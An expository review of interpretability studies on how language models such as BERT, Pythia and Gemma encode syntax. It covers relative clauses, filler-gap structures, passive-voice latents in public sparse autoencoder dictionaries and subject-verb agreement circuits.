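| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
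| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe finds the start of a phrase fairly well, yet removing that information does not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues note a more general problem with deletion: a model may still perform well if it has another route to the same information.

Parts of speech clearly matter, since deleting the directions that encode them does far more damage than deleting random ones. The 7.1% figure is weaker evidence for dependency labels than it looks, because the edit removed nearly all of BERT's dimensions, and removing as many at random does almost as much harm. Making just 12 parts of speech unreadable meant removing 264 directions, so a property that one probe can read may also be encoded outside the directions that probe uses.

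### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) reversed BERT's representation of whether a word is inside a relative clause, instead of deleting it. They gave BERT sentences with a blank to fill, such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The blank is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb should agree with "skater". If BERT represented the blank as inside the clause, it should be more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

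The researchers trained eight orthogonal linear probes to separate words inside a relative clause from words outside. They then edited the activation at the blank so that all eight probes classified it as inside. For example, if positive projections mean "inside" and the activation has projections of −0.5 and 0.3 onto two of the directions, the edit flips the sign of the first and multiplies both by four, giving 2 and 1.2. The edit changes nothing outside the eight-dimensional subspace. All the training sentences were in the past tense, so the probes could not learn the difference between "is" and "are" instead.

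In BERT-base, which has 12 layers, the edit worked as predicted in layers 5 to 8. At layer 7 it raised the probability of the wrong verb form by 14 percentage points, from about 8%. The opposite edit, towards "outside", lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. On sentences that BERT originally got wrong, the opposite edit lowered the error by up to 16 points. Edits in ten random subspaces of the same size produced no such pattern, and the targeted edits had no significant effect where both nouns were singular or both plural.

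Two of the five kinds of relative clause in the study were passive, as in "the conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee". On average, an edit learned from one kind also changed agreement around the other kinds, though less strongly. BERT therefore seems to represent the boundaries of active and passive clauses in partly the same way. The shared part of the representation cannot distinguish active from passive, so this result is evidence about clause boundaries and not about voice.

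### Fillers and gaps

In "Who did the man like?", "who" is the object of "like" but stands at the front, and the usual object position after the verb is empty. Linguists call the fronted word the filler and the empty position the gap. A relative clause can have the same structure. In "the boy who the man liked", the filler is "who" and the gap follows "liked". A model that processes text from left to right needs some record of the filler when it reaches the verb, because the sentence can end after "I know who the man liked" but needs an object after "I know that the man liked".

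Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, wrote templates for minimal pairs of this kind in seven constructions. Here are four of them, with the next word that each sentence calls for:

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked → full stop | I know that the man liked → "him" |
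| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → "was" | The boy and the man liked → "him" |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → full stop | It was clear that the man liked → "the boy" |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked → full stop | Actually, the man liked → "the boy" |

The topicalization pair is the closest to a contrast in clause order, because its two sentences, once complete, have the same meaning and differ only in which phrase comes first. "When he left, she slept" differs from this pair because neither verb is missing an object, so the model has no gap to track.

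### Swapping one coordinate between two sentences

Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), to find a direction for the filler. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as patching in a transformed basis. It rotates the activation space onto new coordinate axes, swaps some of the new coordinates between two sentences, and rotates back. Training finds the rotation that makes the swap most effective. The grammar studies swap only one coordinate, so they learn only one axis, a direction a.

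Let b be the activation on the base sentence, "I know that the man liked", and s the activation at the same place in the source sentence, "I know who the man liked". The swap is

b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a

For example, take a = (0.6, 0.8, 0), b = (1, 0, 2) and s = (2, 1, 5). The projections onto a are 0.6 for b and 2 for s. The swap adds the difference, 1.4, times a to b, which gives b′ = (1.84, 1.12, 2). The projection of b′ onto a is 2, the same as the source's, but its third coordinate is still the base value, 2, not the source value, 5.

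The direction a starts out random. The researchers run the model on the base sentence, make the swap at one layer and one token, and record the probability of the source sentence's next word, here the full stop. They adjust a to raise that probability and repeat this over many pairs, keeping the model's weights fixed. Unlike probe training, this search looks for the direction that best changes the model's output.

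A direction can do that without representing the property the researchers have in mind. In one of its first tests, the method perfectly aligned part of a network with lexical entailment (roughly, whether one word's meaning implies another's). On closer inspection, that part turned out to be made up of representations of which words were present.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared the search with simpler methods on 29 grammatical tasks. They scored each swap by how far it moved the odds:

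score = log [ p(base word) / p(source word) before × p(source word) / p(base word) after ]

If "him" is nine times as likely as the full stop before the swap, and the full stop is nine times as likely as "him" afterwards, the score is ln 81, or about 4.4. A score of 4.4 does not always mean that the prediction flips. If "him" starts out 1,000 times as likely as the full stop, it is still about 12 times as likely after the swap.

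On the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models, the learned directions averaged 9.95. Directions from linear probes averaged 3.42, differences in means 2.91 and random directions 0.01. But the search can also force a model to produce arbitrary words, so a high raw score partly reflects the power of the search. When Arora and colleagues adjusted for this with a control task, like the one for probe selectivity, the learned directions dropped to 2.48, below the probes (3.79) and the differences in means (2.85). Probes came out ahead on the adjusted score in every Pythia model they tested with 160 million parameters or more.

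### A direction shared by seven constructions

Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction for each layer and word position from the filler onwards, mainly in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. In one experiment they trained on six constructions and tested on the seventh. If the model handled questions and clefts in unrelated ways, a direction trained without clefts should have no effect on them.

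The experiments had two controls. One was subject–verb agreement, which also links two separated words but involves no gap. The other compared verbs that take an object ("liked") with verbs that don't ("ran"), and had the same next words as the filler-gap pairs, "him" or a full stop. A direction that merely made full stops more likely should work there too. In single-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on the unseen construction than on either control, at every position. Results were similar in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models.

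The constructions share directions unevenly. Directions worked better when the training and test fillers were both animate or both inanimate, even within one construction, although English grammar treats "who" and "what" alike in these sentences. Directions learned from other constructions worked well on rare ones such as the pseudo-cleft ("Who the man liked was…"). Little transferred to or from relative clauses, the most common of the seven constructions.

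The directions also transferred poorly to longer sentences. Boguraev and colleagues tested directions from single-clause sentences on sentences with a second clause between filler and gap, such as "I know who the man said that the girl liked". The directions worked up to the first subject, before anything in the sentence shows that another clause is coming. They failed around the first verb and worked again at the second, where the gap is. A direction that marks an open gap therefore does not work equally well at every word between the filler and the gap.

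### The attention heads that move the filler

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) asked which parts of the model put the information there. They used ordinary patching on whole components, which needs no training. They tested the same seven constructions on three Pythia and two Gemma 3 models, with sentences about capital cities as a control.

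An attention layer has several heads that each move information between tokens separately. In Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, three heads stood out in all seven constructions: two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, counting from zero. The early layers process the filler at its own position, and these heads then move the information to the verb. The effect of patching the residual stream at the verb rises sharply around layer 7. The same heads stood out in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions.

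Kumon and Yanaka also multiplied the three heads' outputs by up to 1.5. Pythia 1B then did better on most tests of distinguishing grammatical filler-gap sentences from ungrammatical ones, except where its score was already near the maximum. It also improved on other constructions, including agreement across an intervening phrase, so the heads may handle links between distant words in general.

Even related constructions do not always depend on the same model components. "Any" needs a licensing word such as "no" or "only", as in "No student liked any". Kumon and Yanaka tested eight constructions that license "any" and found that the important components differed from one construction to the next.

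### Gaps that coordination blocks

English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but find "I know what she drank whiskey and played" unnatural. In the second sentence, "and" joins two unrelated actions, and only the object of "played" has moved to the front. Linguists call such structures islands because the filler (here, "what") cannot move out of them. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) measured how strongly 25 models predicted a gap in each of 33 pairs of verb phrases that people had rated for acceptability. Across the pairs, the correlation between a model's predictions and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

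Boguraev and Mahowald then trained directions on plain questions like "I saw what she got" in GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B, and applied them to the joined verb phrases. These directions worked better the more strongly a model predicted a gap. So the models seem to use the same mechanism in both cases, with islands blocking it to varying degrees. To check that the search wasn't forcing the result, they trained a second set of directions on the same pairs with the labels flipped, and report the difference in score between the two sets.

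Another set of directions separated acceptable from unacceptable pairs and took effect from the first verb onward. This may reflect vocabulary more than syntax, because a simple classifier predicted acceptability with 100% accuracy from the average word vector of the first verb phrase alone.

One of these directions, at "and" in GPT-2, is somewhat relevant to clause order. Boguraev and Mahowald projected 100,000 short passages from old books onto it. Near one end were passages like "crept up and stolen", where one event leads to the next, and near the other were lists like "meat and bread". Items in a list can be reordered freely, unlike most events in a sequence. The direction may therefore distinguish sequences from lists, though this interpretation comes from looking through examples. Even if it does, it wouldn't indicate which of two clauses comes first.

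### Child-sized data and other languages

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, looked for the shared direction in a small model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 12. They compared questions, which are common, with topicalization, which is almost absent from speech to children. In the fully trained model, directions trained and tested on the same construction scored 10.56 for questions and 9.79 for topicalization. Directions tested on the other construction scored lower, at 7.82 from topicalization to questions and 6.21 from questions to topicalization.

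The 9.79 result is the most direct evidence in these studies that one direction can control the effects of phrase order. However, the intervention changes whether the model predicts an object after the verb, and Desai and Nair caution that punctuation may account for some of their results. Effects were weak after 10 million words of training, about the input of a child between two and five, although children show signs of handling filler-gap sentences at 18 months.

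In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) applied directions learned in one language to others. For filler-gap sentences, they used English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian, in four models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. The directions worked across languages, and significantly better than they did on two controls. One control kept the sentences but replaced the next words with unrelated ones such as "dog" and "give", and the other applied the directions to a different grammatical phenomenon.

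Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar syntax. Each standard deviation of syntactic distance lowered the score by 0.54 at the filler, 0.78 at the subject and 1.04 at the verb. Belonging to the same language family made no significant difference for filler-gap sentences.

### A route the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised the objection mentioned earlier, that a swap can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. This objection applies to all the learned directions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 2 when there is a filler and 0 when there isn't, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the next word, but it is 0 in both sentences. The source, which has a filler, is then (2, 0), and the base, which doesn't, is (0, 0). Swapping either coordinate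 alone leaves the output unchanged, so neither is useful to the search by itself.

If a is the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), the source has a projection of 1.41 and the base has 0, so the swap adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) and gives (1, 1). The second coordinate changes from 0 to 1, a value it has in neither sentence, and the prediction changes. The direction looks like a representation of the filler even though the model was never using it.

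Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this illusion in GPT-2-style name prediction, inside a feed-forward layer. Such layers have many directions that don't affect their output, which makes the mixture easy to find. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

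Most of the filler-gap directions are in the residual stream, which makes it less likely that intervening on them works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, although Boguraev and Mahowald also trained some inside feed-forward layers. The controls with random or flipped labels show that a direction does not push the model towards just any word, but they don't rule out an unused pathway that makes the model predict a full stop. Transfer to new constructions doesn't rule one out either, because an unused coordinate could encode the filler in all of them.

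Kumon and Yanaka's patching is a better answer because it gives each head an output that the head really produced on another sentence, so it cannot create the kind of mixture in the example. They also found that the learned directions failed to generalize to sentences with new vocabulary and new templates, while whole-component patching gave the same pattern of results as before. They point out that the earlier English study had used some of the same next words in training and testing.

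Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues tried a milder version of this test that kept the sentences and changed only the next words, for instance from "the" and a full stop to "a" and a comma. Their directions for number agreement passed. For filler-gap sentences, scores were higher than with random words, but the difference was not significant at most of the positions.

### One direction for each layer and position

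The swaps support the third sense of "localised", in which intervening on one direction changes a property, here whether a gap is still open. The relevant token position shifts as the model reads. In Pythia 1B, it is the filler's position in the early layers and the verb's from about layer 7. The search fits a new direction at each layer and position, so the "one direction" is a set of directions, and nobody has shown that they are the same. The swaps also don't show that the information is confined to these directions, since directions from probes and differences in means also change the prediction.

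None of the filler-gap studies trained a direction to tell active sentences from passive ones. Learning each direction required labelled pairs and a known next word, so the researchers had decided in advance what to look for. These directions therefore differ from the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which learns them without such labels.

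## Gemma Scope and its passive-voice latents

Anyone can search public dictionaries for latents labelled "passive voice" in minutes, without training an autoencoder or writing a minimal pair. It takes a separate test to find out whether such a latent responds to the passive itself or only to words that often come with it, such as "was" and "by".

### What Gemma Scope covers

Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope mainly on the base versions of Gemma 2, which are not tuned to follow instructions. It covers all 26 layers of the 2B model, all 42 layers of the 9B model, and three layers of the 27B model. In the two smaller models, each layer has separate dictionaries for the output of the attention step, the output of the feed-forward step, and the residual stream after both.

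Every site in the 2B model has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and every site in the 9B model has 16,000 and 131,000. For the residual stream at one middle layer of each model (layer 12 in the 2B and layer 20 in the 9B, counting from zero), the widths double up to about a million, so researchers can see what happens to a latent as the dictionary grows. The main release contains more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap. Training the dictionaries took over a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3.

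Lieberum and colleagues trained several dictionaries for each site and width, more than 2,000 in total. They used different values of the penalty weight λ, so L0 varies even among dictionaries with the same site and width. The Gemma Scope dictionaries discussed below have L0s between 69 and 114.

All the Gemma Scope autoencoders use the JumpReLU activation function, whose thresholds are hard to train. A tiny change in a threshold usually switches no latent on or off, so a penalty that counts active latents gives no signal about which way to move the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that signal from the scores that fall close to the threshold.

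They measured reconstruction in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the autoencoder's error with the error from always guessing the average activation, x̄:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Delta loss is the increase in the language model's prediction error when x̂ replaces x. It was consistently higher for the residual stream than for the other sites, probably because every later layer reads from the residual stream.

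Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public dictionaries, lists scores for the 16,000-latent dictionary at layer 12 of the 2B model. With an average of 80 active latents, the dictionary accounts for 75% of the variance and raises the loss from 2.94 to 3.05, which is like multiplying the probability of each correct next token by about 0.9. The unexplained 25% could still contain much of what the model represents about voice, since passives are uncommon and errors on them would barely change a loss averaged over all text.

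Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position. In the middle of the 9B model, the error is close to zero on the first few tokens of a text and then rises quickly. Minimal pairs of six or eight tokens therefore get unusually good reconstructions, and a latent that works on them may do worse on the same sentences far into a document.

### Gemma Scope 2 and other public sets

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the collection to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also changed the training. The original penalty always pushes the number of active latents down, while the new one pulls it towards a target:

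penalty = λ (2/L*) (L − L*)²

Here L is the number of active latents and L* is the target. With a target of 50, the penalty is 4λ for either 40 or 60 active latents. The targets range from 10 to 150.

A further penalty applies to latents that fire too often, and McDougall and colleagues found that a strong version eliminates every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. Most English clauses are active, so a latent that fired throughout every active clause would far exceed that limit. At best, the active voice could have a latent that fires only on selected tokens, such as the verb.

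Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions another change, a Matryoshka loss, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to rebuild the activation on their own. As a result, specialised latents absorb general ones less often. The release also includes crosscoders, which are trained on four layers at once and suit properties represented across several layers.

Other groups have released comparable sets. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained the 256 dictionaries in *Llama Scope* on Llama 3.1 8B. They used the TopK rule during training, then replaced it with a threshold that lets through the same number of latents on average, so a passive latent no longer drops out just because other latents score higher on that token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers only the residual stream and keeps the top 50 or 100 latents on each token.

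| Set | Language models | Latents per dictionary | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, part of 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | Three layers of 9B |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | All five sizes |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 and 128,000 | None |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,000 to 128,000 | One of the seven |

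*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Its training text and Llama Scope's are public, while Google and the Qwen team used private data.

### How to look up a latent

Neuronpedia lets visitors search some 50 million latents and other vectors. They can type "passive voice" to find labels with a similar meaning, or enter a sentence to find the latents that fire most strongly on it. Each latent has its own page, and Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains how to read it.

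The most direct evidence on the page is the texts on which the latent is most active, shown with its activation on each token. For most of the entries below, the label at the top of the page comes from a method that OpenAI developed for neurons and Neuronpedia adapted, according to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*. A labelling model receives tokens paired with activation values and describes what the tokens with high values have in common.

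The page also lists the tokens the latent promotes and suppresses most. They are ranked by the product of the latent's decoder direction and the vector the model uses to score each next token. A high product means that increasing the latent's activation directly makes that token more likely. The calculation ignores the layers between the latent and the output, so it is more reliable for latents in late layers than in early ones.

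A latent's density is the share of tokens on which it fires, which limits how many passives it can cover. About 17% of the sentences in Shi and colleagues' test were passive. If sentences average 25 tokens, a latent that fires once in each passive sentence should have a density of about 0.17/25, or 0.7%. This is only a rough guide, because the texts differ, but a latent with a much lower density must miss most passives.

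Visitors can also type in their own sentence to see where the latent fires, or use the latent to steer the model. Neuronpedia shows the normal and steered replies side by side and lets visitors set the steering strength, the temperature (how random the text is) and the random seed. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so any difference between the replies comes from the steering.

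### Events without a doer

Neuronpedia labels latent 3372 at layer 1 of Gemma 2 9B "passive voice constructions". The latent activates on 1.1% of tokens, which is often enough to cover every passive. It promotes Dutch "wordt" and Polish "zostać", which are both used to form passives, and Swedish "användas" ("to be used"). But it also promotes "occurs", "exists" and "happens", which are active.

These active verbs, like many passives, describe events without a doer, so the latent might respond to that feature. If so, it should fire more on "An accident happened" than on "The cat was chased by the dog", which names the doer. The list is weak evidence either way, because 40 layers separate this latent from the output.

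An older dictionary for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has a similar latent, number 4614 at layer 7. Its two labels on Neuronpedia both describe passives. It promotes "exchanged" and "shown", but also "underway" and "abound". "Talks are underway" and "rumours abound" are active sentences that again mention no doer. The latent fires on 0.29% of tokens, so it probably covers fewer than half of all passives.

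### One latent, two labels

Neuronpedia has two conflicting labels for latent 5937 at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o mini's label describes the verb "to be" in general, while Claude Haiku 4.5's describes "can be" followed by a participle or an adjective. Claude Haiku 4.5 calls this pattern passive, but a clause with an adjective, such as "It can be cold", is active.

The promoted tokens suggest something else. They include "easily", "conceivably" and the Spanish and Italian words for "easily", which all fit naturally after "can". The suppressed tokens include "able", "ability" and the French and Chinese words for "can", which would be redundant there. Perhaps the latent responds to "can", with or without a passive. Three sentences would separate these readings:

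| Sentence | If the latent is for "to be" | If it is for "can be" | If it is for "can" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door was painted | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| The door can be opened | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| She can swim | Silent | Silent | Fires |

A label is a hypothesis about where the latent will fire on new text. At least one of the labels here must be wrong.

GPT-2 has more cases like this. On Neuronpedia, latent 8899 at layer 4 has one label for passives with "to be" and another for the phrase "has been". It promotes "subjected", "deemed" and "replaced", which would form a passive after "been", but also "able" and "unable", which can follow "been" without forming one. Latent 56 at layer 8 is labelled "verbs in the passive voice", but its top promoted token is "able", and it also promotes "helpful" and "extremely". Another latent has the label "passive voice statements" and a competing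 one about the word "was". It promotes "assassinated", "accused" and "sentenced", which suit the passive but could also reflect news stories about crime.

Some top-token lists don't help interpret the latent. Latent 2363 at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B has a passive label on Neuronpedia, but its top tokens are mostly fragments of computer code. Neuronpedia labels Llama Scope's latent 89644 at layer 15 "passive voice constructions", but the latent barely promotes any token. Its density is 0.032%, so by the estimate above it fires on at most about one passive in twenty. The label is therefore far too broad, even if every text it was based on contains a passive.

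### The word "by" in several languages

Neuronpedia's label for latent 485 at layer 10 of the original Gemma 2B describes only the word "by". In Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia labels latent 9877 at layer 53 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B "passive constructions with 'by'". This latent strongly promotes "by", along with Indonesian "oleh", Persian "توسط", Hindi "द्वारा" and Chinese "由".

The promoted tokens in other languages rule out a simple match with the English spelling. "Oleh" introduces a doer and would not translate the "by" in "stood by the door". This latent, at 85% of the model's depth, therefore seems to prepare the model to name a doer. Naming a doer is closer to the passive than the word "by" is, but "a novel by Austen" names a doer without a passive verb, and "The cat was chased" is passive without naming one. The name of the labelling method suggests that the labelling model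 saw the promoted tokens. If so, they are not independent evidence for the label.

### What label scores miss

Developers of dictionaries test their labels. McDougall and colleagues gave a language model a label and a mix of texts and asked it to pick out the texts on which the latent fires. In a similar test of 1,000 latents from the layer 12 dictionary described above, labels scored 0.83 on average. The settings on Neuronpedia list ten random texts for each latent and a few on which it fires. Suppose a latent fires on every "was" but is labeled "passive voice". Its top texts may well contain passives and most of the random texts won't, so the wrong label can score highly. A sentence like "She was tired" would expose the mistake, but the random texts may not include one.

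A latent can also fail to fire on text that fits its label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested this by generating new texts similar to the ones that activate a latent. Human judges could not tell these texts from real examples, but many latents with a clear interpretation often failed to fire on them, which the paper calls poor sensitivity. A passive latent with this problem would miss ordinary passives, so a sentence that didn't activate it could still be passive.

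### Sentences that separate marker from category

A test of a passive latent needs a definition of the passive that doesn't depend on "was" or "by". *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (2019) provides one: the doer is missing or moves into a "by" phrase, and the verb is a past participle. A form of "be" is typical but optional. Five sentences are enough to distinguish a latent for the passive from latents for its markers:

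| Sentence | "Be" latent | "By" latent | Participle latent | Passive latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was tired | Fires | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| The man bitten by the dog ran | Silent | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| He got fired | Silent | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| She stood by the door | Silent | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| The dog had bitten the man | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent |

"Tired" looks like a participle but works as an adjective here, since we can say "very tired". "Bitten" is better than "chased" for the second sentence because it differs from the past tense, "bit". After "The man chased", the sentence could still continue with "the dog", so the passive would not be clear until "by".

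A proper test would repeat each pattern with many verbs and nouns, and measure the latent's activation at the participle and on the tokens after it, since the passive isn't yet clear at "was". In steering experiments, researchers should count passive clauses rather than markers such as "by", because turning a latent up may only produce more phrases like "by the door".

Nobody appears to have published such a test for any of these latents, so the evidence that they represent the passive as a category comes from their labels and token lists. Several of those labels and lists suggest that the latents represent something else.

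### Choices that change what a search finds

Wider dictionaries rebuild activations better at the same L0, but each latent tends to fire on fewer tokens. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* found that average sensitivity also falls as width increases. A search might find one broad passive latent in a dictionary of 16,000 latents but several narrow ones in a dictionary of a million. Google DeepMind recommends 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for studying behavioural traits, but that advice isn't specific to grammar.

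L0 can change what a latent represents, as well as how often it fires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that a dictionary whose L0 is too low mixes features that often occur together. Suppose "was" adds (1, 0) to an activation and the passive adds (0, 1). Then "was chased" is at (1, 1), "was tired" at (1, 0) and "got chased" at (0, 1). With one latent for each axis, the dictionary needs two active latents to rebuild "was chased". If a diagonal latent, (0.71, 0.71), replaces the passive one, the dictionary can rebuild "was chased" and "was tired" exactly with one active latent each, so a low L0 favours the diagonal latent.

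The diagonal latent scores 1.41 on "was chased" and 0.71 on both "was tired" and "got chased", so any threshold that excludes "was tired" also excludes "got chased". Steering with it would add "was" along with the passive. An L0 that is too high also mixes features, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most commonly used dictionaries have an L0 that is too low. Anyone who finds a promising passive latent should therefore look for it again in a dictionary with a higher L0.

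Neuronpedia's GPT-2 entries at layers 4, 7 and 8 use the vector that enters the layer, while its Gemma entries use the vector that leaves it, so GPT-2's layer 7 corresponds to layer 6 in the Gemma numbering. A latent's number identifies it only within its own dictionary. Latent 3372 in a layer 1 dictionary with a different L0 may represent something unrelated, so a study needs to report the model, site, layer, width and L0 along with the number.

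A latent from a base model may still be useful for the instruction-tuned version. Lieberum and colleagues used base-model dictionaries to reconstruct the activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B while it wrote replies. These dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the tuned model did, though the gap in unexplained variance was larger. The researchers suggest that tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features and adds some new ones for chat. If so, a passive-voice latent would probably survive tuning, though it might fire more or less often.

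The labels also come from different texts. Neuronpedia ran the Gemma 2 dictionaries on a broad collection of documents and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 dictionary on chat conversations. The same latent could therefore have a different density and label on each set of texts, even if its direction did not change.

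## Number agreement and garden-path sentences traced through latents

Researchers can start from one grammatical choice and search the dictionary for latents that affect it, instead of starting from labelled latents. Subject–verb agreement is the best-studied case because a single word shows the model's choice. After "The keys to the cabinet", an experimenter only has to compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would wrongly choose "is". Voice is harder to test this way because "was" alone doesn't show whether a clause is active or passive.

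In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) break agreement into three steps: storing the subject's number, moving it to the position just before the verb, and making the matching verb form more likely. Hao and Linzen (2023) had already shown that BERT stores number linearly, since editing a linear encoding of the subject's number also changed the number of the predicted verb. Dictionaries let researchers look for the intermediate steps.

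### Estimating every latent's effect at once

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced agreement through Pythia 70M, a six-layer model. They trained dictionaries of about 33,000 latents each on the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream of every layer. They wanted to find a circuit, a small set of latents and connections that produces a given behaviour.

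The direct way to test a latent is to patch it. Take "The teacher" as the original sentence and "The teachers" as the source, and let m be log p("are") − log p("is"). If a is the latent's activation value, its effect is

effect = m(original, with a set to its source value) − m(original)

This takes a separate run of the model for each latent, and there are more than half a million latents at every token. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

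effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to a, at the original value) × (source value − original value)

Two forward runs give the latents' values on both sentences, and one backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives all the slopes. The estimate is first-order, meaning it assumes that m changes linearly with each latent's value. If a latent has the value 0 on "teacher" and 3 on "teachers", and the slope at 0 is 0.5, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

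The estimate is inaccurate when m doesn't change linearly with the latent. Suppose the latent goes from 0 to 3, and m stays constant until the latent passes 1, then rises by 1 for each further unit. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slopes at ten points between the latent's two values. In the example, seven of the ten points lie above 1, so the average slope is 0.7 and the estimate is 2.1. When they compared estimates with true effects, the single-slope estimate was accurate for most latents but too low in the earliest layers, and averaging corrected much of the error.

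### The agreement circuit

To score a circuit, Marks and colleagues hold everything outside it at its average value and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (m of circuit − m of empty circuit) / (m of full model − m of empty circuit)

A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference for the right verb. The test sentences had simple subjects ("The parents"), subjects followed by a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"), or verbs inside or after a relative clause. A node is either a latent or a reconstruction error at one token, and fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour. Circuits built from neurons instead of latents needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it.

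These scores exclude the first two layers, where latents respond to specific words that may not occur in the test sentences. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the reconstruction errors in the residual stream, so the dictionaries miss some of what the model needs for agreement.

The advantage over neurons may also be smaller than it looks. Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special role. According to Yao and colleagues, a 2026 study found that circuits made of units inside the feed-forward layers can be as sparse as circuits of latents. The results also depend on how effects are estimated. *RelP* (2025), which calculates the slopes differently, found more faithful neuron circuits than slope averaging did on the same Pythia 70M agreement task. It also did better on circuits of latents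 when the attention and feed-forward errors were left out.

Marks and colleagues examined agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", by keeping only the 86 strongest nodes. This readable version has a faithfulness of 0.21, so it explains about a fifth of the behaviour. It has two routes. In one, latents detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs in general. In the other, latents that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move information about the subject's number to the end of that phrase.

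This circuit shares more than 85% of its latents with the one for prepositional phrases. Many of the shared latents fire at the start of both relative clauses and prepositional phrases, so they seem to mark modifiers of the subject rather than relative clauses specifically.

### From a plural noun to a plural verb

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traced number through Pythia 70M in much more detail. They trained dictionaries on what each attention and feed-forward step adds to the residual stream, rather than on the stream itself. They also trained dictionaries on the embeddings, where number enters the model, and on the vectors used to score each possible next token, where it leaves.

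They also replaced the usual single pair of verbs with 367 pairs. "Is" and "are" can begin a progressive ("is running"), and "has" and "have" can begin a perfect ("has run"), so a latent for either construction could look like a latent for number. Their score averages the log ratios of singular to plural forms, gives more weight to likely verbs, and penalizes edits that change which verb comes next rather than its form.

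To measure how strongly one latent affects another, or the verb, they exchange its value between paired sentences such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". For an edit to the plural sentence,

strength = (edited score − plural score) / (singular score − plural score)

A strength of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the plural sentence gives the same score as the singular one. For example, latent 134 in the first feed-forward step fires on plural nouns. Setting it to its singular value on the subject moved latent 966, a plural-verb latent in the final attention step, 75% of the way to its own singular value at the last token.

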